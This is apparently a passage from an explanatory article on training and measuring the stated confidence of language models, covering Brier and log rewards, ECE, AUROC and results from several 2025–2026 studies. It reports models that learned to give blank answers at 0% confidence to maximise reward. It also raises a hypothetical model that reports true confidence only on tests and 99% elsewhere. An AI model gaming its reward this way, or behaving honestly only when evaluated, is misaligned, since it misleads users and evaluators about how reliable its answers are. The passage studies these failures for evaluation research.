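For all four models, recalibrated stated confidence has a better ECE than token probability but a worse AUROC, so a developer who chose between them by ECE would always pick the less informative one. Part of the difference in ECE comes from the correction methods, because isotonic regression can fit a much more flexible curve than temperature scaling. GPT-4o's ECE of 0.001 is probably also partly luck, since noise alone would typically produce an ECE of about 0.012 on 1,000 questions, even with a single bin.

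### Training on correctness alone

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model tries each question several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the highly rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, training doesn't penalize overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports ECEs above 0.3 on mathematics for every model it tested, and finds that this kind of training made the overconfidence worse.

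In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model got 63% right, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores it would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

### Rewards for a model that chooses its answer

A language model chooses its answer as well as its confidence, so it can influence which event is scored, even when a proper score penalizes bad confidence.

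If an answer has probability p of being right and the model is rewarded only through a Brier penalty, its best choice is to state a confidence of p, which gives an expected reward of −p(1 − p). An honest attempt with an 80% chance of being right therefore gets −0.16 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, such as a blank, gets 0 if the model states 0% confidence. The wrong answer gets the higher reward even though the Brier score is proper.

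Damani and colleagues add a reward of 1 for a right answer. With c equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the total reward is

$$R = c-(q-c)^2.$$

The confidence affects only the second term, so stating p is still best. The expected reward is then

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2.$$

This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

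The log score doesn't work in the same way. If the log loss replaces the Brier penalty, the best expected reward is

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

For an attempt with a 50% chance of being right, this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the wrong answer wins again.

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier penalty only | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
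| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the log penalty, an answer that is certain to be wrong has a higher expected reward than any attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Below about 27%, the expected reward falls as the chance of being right rises, so the reward favors an answer with a 5% chance over one with a 20% chance.

When a model's stated confidence is below 50%, both penalties are larger for a right answer than for a wrong one, but only the Brier penalty has a limit on the difference. At confidence q, the Brier penalty is (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. The difference is 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1, so a reward of 1 for correctness always offsets it. Under the log penalty, the difference is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero. No fixed reward can always offset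 that, although a reward of about 4.6 would be enough if the model had to keep its confidence between 1% and 99%.

The size of the reward for a right answer also matters with the Brier penalty. If that reward were only 0.5, an answer with probability p of being right would have a best expected total of p² − p/2, which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. An answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would score 0 and so beat any attempt with a smaller than 50% chance of being right.

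### Models that learned to answer wrongly

Damani and colleagues took the model they had already trained to answer HotpotQA questions and trained it further with the Brier penalty alone. Its accuracy fell to 0%. It gave blank or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its ECE and Brier score were both perfect.

They then repeated the training but applied the penalty only to the part of the output that discusses and states the confidence, which removed the incentive to change the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62% and the ECE was 0.08. But the AUROC was only 0.53, and the Brier score of 0.24 was about what the model would have got by stating 62% confidence for every answer.

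In an artificial test of the log penalty, the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to guess the next one. The instructions also allowed an invalid answer with 0% confidence. With the correctness reward and the log penalty, the model learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy was zero and its ECE was 0.00. With the Brier penalty instead, it guessed right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

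The log penalty caused no such collapse on HotpotQA, where the model got 59.5% right, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. Damani and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the questions and the size of the model. The instructions in the artificial task probably also made the bad strategy easier to find by describing it.

### How much information does the training add?

Adding the Brier penalty to the correctness reward barely changed accuracy on HotpotQA and lowered ECE. The table compares models trained on correctness alone with models trained on both. The last column gives the Brier score that the models trained on both would have got if they had always stated their overall accuracy as their confidence.

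| Starting model | ECE, correctness only | ECE, both | AUROC, correctness only | AUROC, both | Brier score, both | Always stating accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

All three models became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but only the first got a better Brier score than it would have by giving every answer the same confidence. Its score improved from 0.37 to 0.21, mostly because it stopped giving 100% confidence. A constant confidence of 62% would also have achieved most of that improvement.

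The first model did better on a version of HotpotQA in which the researchers had removed some of the necessary paragraphs. Its AUROC was 0.80, and its Brier score was 0.19, compared with the 0.25 it would have scored by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. A missing paragraph is probably an unusually clear sign that the answer may be wrong.

On mathematics, the model trained on both rewards had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.67. A separate classifier that Damani and colleagues trained to judge another model's answers had the same ECE but an AUROC of 0.78. This approach requires running two large models, but the classifier has no control over the answers it judges, so it can't improve its score by making them wrong.

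A model whose confidence is uninformative can still appear well calibrated on an easy test. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, both of the Qwen2.5-7B models trained on HotpotQA got about 91% right. The one trained on correctness alone was nearly always highly confident, which roughly matched its accuracy, so its ECE was 0.09 although its AUROC was 0.50. The one trained on both rewards had an AUROC of 0.73 but an ECE of 0.30. The first model even had the better Brier score, at 0.09 compared with 0.17. Recalibration could correct the second model's confidence levels, but it could not make the first model's confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, both got only about 12% right, and the first model's ECE was 0.88 compared with 0.34 for the second.

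### A model that always said 80%

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared several calibration rewards on the same models. In one method, the model stated its confidence before it began reasoning. On held-out mathematics problems, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way had an ECE of 0.023, nearly the best in the comparison. But its AUROC was 0.508 and its Brier score was 0.143, about what it would have got by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every problem. The same model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward had a slightly worse ECE of 0.029, but a better AUROC (0.807) and a better Brier score (0.110).

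We can tell from the first model's results on other tests which confidence it always gave, because the ECE of a model that always gives the same confidence is the gap between that confidence and its accuracy.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.828 | 0.023 | 0.805 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 0.621 | 0.183 | 0.804 |
| GPQA, expert-level science | 0.614 | 0.190 | 0.804 |
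| SimpleQA | 0.049 | 0.756 | 0.805 |

The model's implied confidence was about 80% on every test, and its Brier scores also matched those of a model that always reports 80% confidence. That was close to its accuracy on mathematics, which it was trained on, but about 76 percentage points too high on SimpleQA. Finlay and colleagues simplified the method from earlier work, so the original version may behave differently.

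The CALIBER method asks a model for its confidence both before and after reasoning. It rewards the first estimate for matching the model's success rate across its attempts at the question, and the second for matching whether that attempt's answer is right. When everything was trained together from the start, the first estimate collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. The training method compares attempts at the same question. If the model states almost the same confidence before each attempt, the rewards for that confidence are almost equal, so differences in the other rewards dominate the comparison.

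Finlay and colleagues avoided the collapse by first training the early estimate alone. The 30-billion-parameter model then had an ECE of 0.022 and an AUROC of 0.797 for its final confidence on mathematics. They used the same mathematics problems to choose which saved version of each model to report and to score that version, so the mathematics figures are probably slightly too good for every method. They kept the same saved versions for the other three tests.

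### Why confidence stays on a few values

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* traces the problem to how models state confidence before calibration training begins. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model states, but in three models, fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%, and even wrong answers usually came with high confidence.

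The paper works out how strongly training pushes a model towards each possible confidence. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states confidence $c_i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for stating it, and $\bar u$ the average reward over all the confidences the model might state. The push towards $c_i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-\bar u).$$

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right, but it says 95% on 98% of its attempts and 50% on the other 2%. The expected Brier penalty is 0.4525 for saying 95% and 0.25 for saying 50%. The penalty for saying 50% is 0.198 below the model's average, but the model says 50% so rarely that the push towards it in training is only 0.02 × 0.198 = 0.004. If the model used both numbers equally often, the push would be about 13 times as strong.

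The paper then trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward. During training the ECE fell, but the AUROC didn't rise and the model kept using only a few confidence values. On eight mathematics tests, however, the trained model's average AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original, so training did make its confidence more informative there. Its confidence still responded weakly to difficulty. Its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on a harder test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

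The proposed solution is to teach the model to use a wide range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. For each attempt at a training question, the target is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the result of the attempt. If the model solves a question 40% of the time, the target is 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one, so the average target across attempts is still 40%. The researchers then select examples so that every target appears equally often.

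On the mathematics tests, reinforcement learning reached an average ECE of 0.09 with this preparation and 0.14 without it, and an AUROC of 0.86 with it and 0.82 without. On eight tests outside mathematics, the preparation alone cut the original model's ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model's confidence became better calibrated but less informative.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also found that trained models used a few confidence values for right and wrong answers alike, even with a calibration reward. It argues that this happens because the models write their confidence as text, and that no change to the reward can fix it. Other results suggest the problem is avoidable. Damani and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B model used the full range of confidences on HotpotQA, many of them between 40% and 80%, and the preparation described above also spread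 the values out.

### What published results include

Papers on calibration training often report more than ECE. Damani and colleagues, Finlay and colleagues, and the paper on confidence priors also report AUROC and the Brier score, while Ghosh and colleagues report resolution itself. Without AUROC, the model that always gave 80% confidence would have looked like one of the best in Finlay and colleagues' comparison.

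Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers' own reports often contain no calibration results. ConfidenceBench uses the Brier score, which mixes calibration with resolution. If a report gives both a model's accuracy, a, and its Brier score on the same questions, readers can at least check whether the Brier score is better (lower) than a(1 − a), the score the model would get by stating a as its confidence on every question.

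### Do models misreport strategically?

These experiments show that optimization can favour uninformative confidence. Blank answers with 0% confidence became common because they earned the highest reward. This explains the results without assuming that the model worked out how it would be scored and hid what it knew to score better. Whether a model would do that is a separate question.

None of these experiments directly tests for strategic misreporting. A good test would need to show that a model has a better estimate than the one it states, and that the stated estimate depends on how the model expects to be scored.

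Two studies offer evidence on whether models have a better estimate than the confidence they state. Ghosh and colleagues found that the agreement between ten answers was much more informative than stated confidence, but a model that answers once may not have access to that information. Kumaran and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Gemma 3 27B's internal state just before it answered. The classifier predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of at most 0.59, compared with about 0.62 for token probability and 0.53 for stated confidence. They therefore found no sign of a much better hidden estimate, although a simple classifier could miss one.

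They also found that when the models could decline to answer, their earlier stated confidence helped predict when they would do so, even after controlling for token probability. This held for all four models, so the ratings weren't just noise, even though they were poor guides to which answers were right.

Ghosh and colleagues' models often passed on questions after stating high confidence in another format. Their confidence numbers and labels also disagreed with each other, though neither of those formats mentioned a score. Sensitivity to wording is enough to explain both results, even if the penalty for wrong answers didn't change what the models reported. Kumaran and colleagues saw the same sensitivity when they told Gemma to decline whenever its confidence was below a given threshold. With their first prompt, it seldom declined, even at high thresholds. With 13 of the 20 paraphrases they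 tried next, it declined more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%.

### Confidence outside the test

No metric computed from test answers can show that a model reports confidence in the same way elsewhere. Suppose two models give the same answers. One always reports its true confidence, while the other does so only on anything that looks like a test and reports 99% everywhere else. Their confidences on the test are identical. ECE, resolution, the Brier score and the truthful calibration measures depend only on those confidences and on which answers were right, so they can't tell the models apart, even with more questions of the same kind.

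A model can also behave differently outside the test without trying to game it. Damani and colleagues' best-calibrated model on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.03 on that dataset and averaged 0.21 on six other question sets. To measure how well a model's confidence works in ordinary use, evaluators have to check a sample of its answers from that use, and the model must not be able to tell which ones they will check.

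Calibration can be partly checked without knowing the right answers. If a question has only one right answer, a model's confidences in different answers should add up to no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the confidences. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on other sets of questions, even after calibration training. This check can expose overconfidence, but a model that assigned 10% confidence to every answer would pass whenever it gave ten or fewer different answers to a question.
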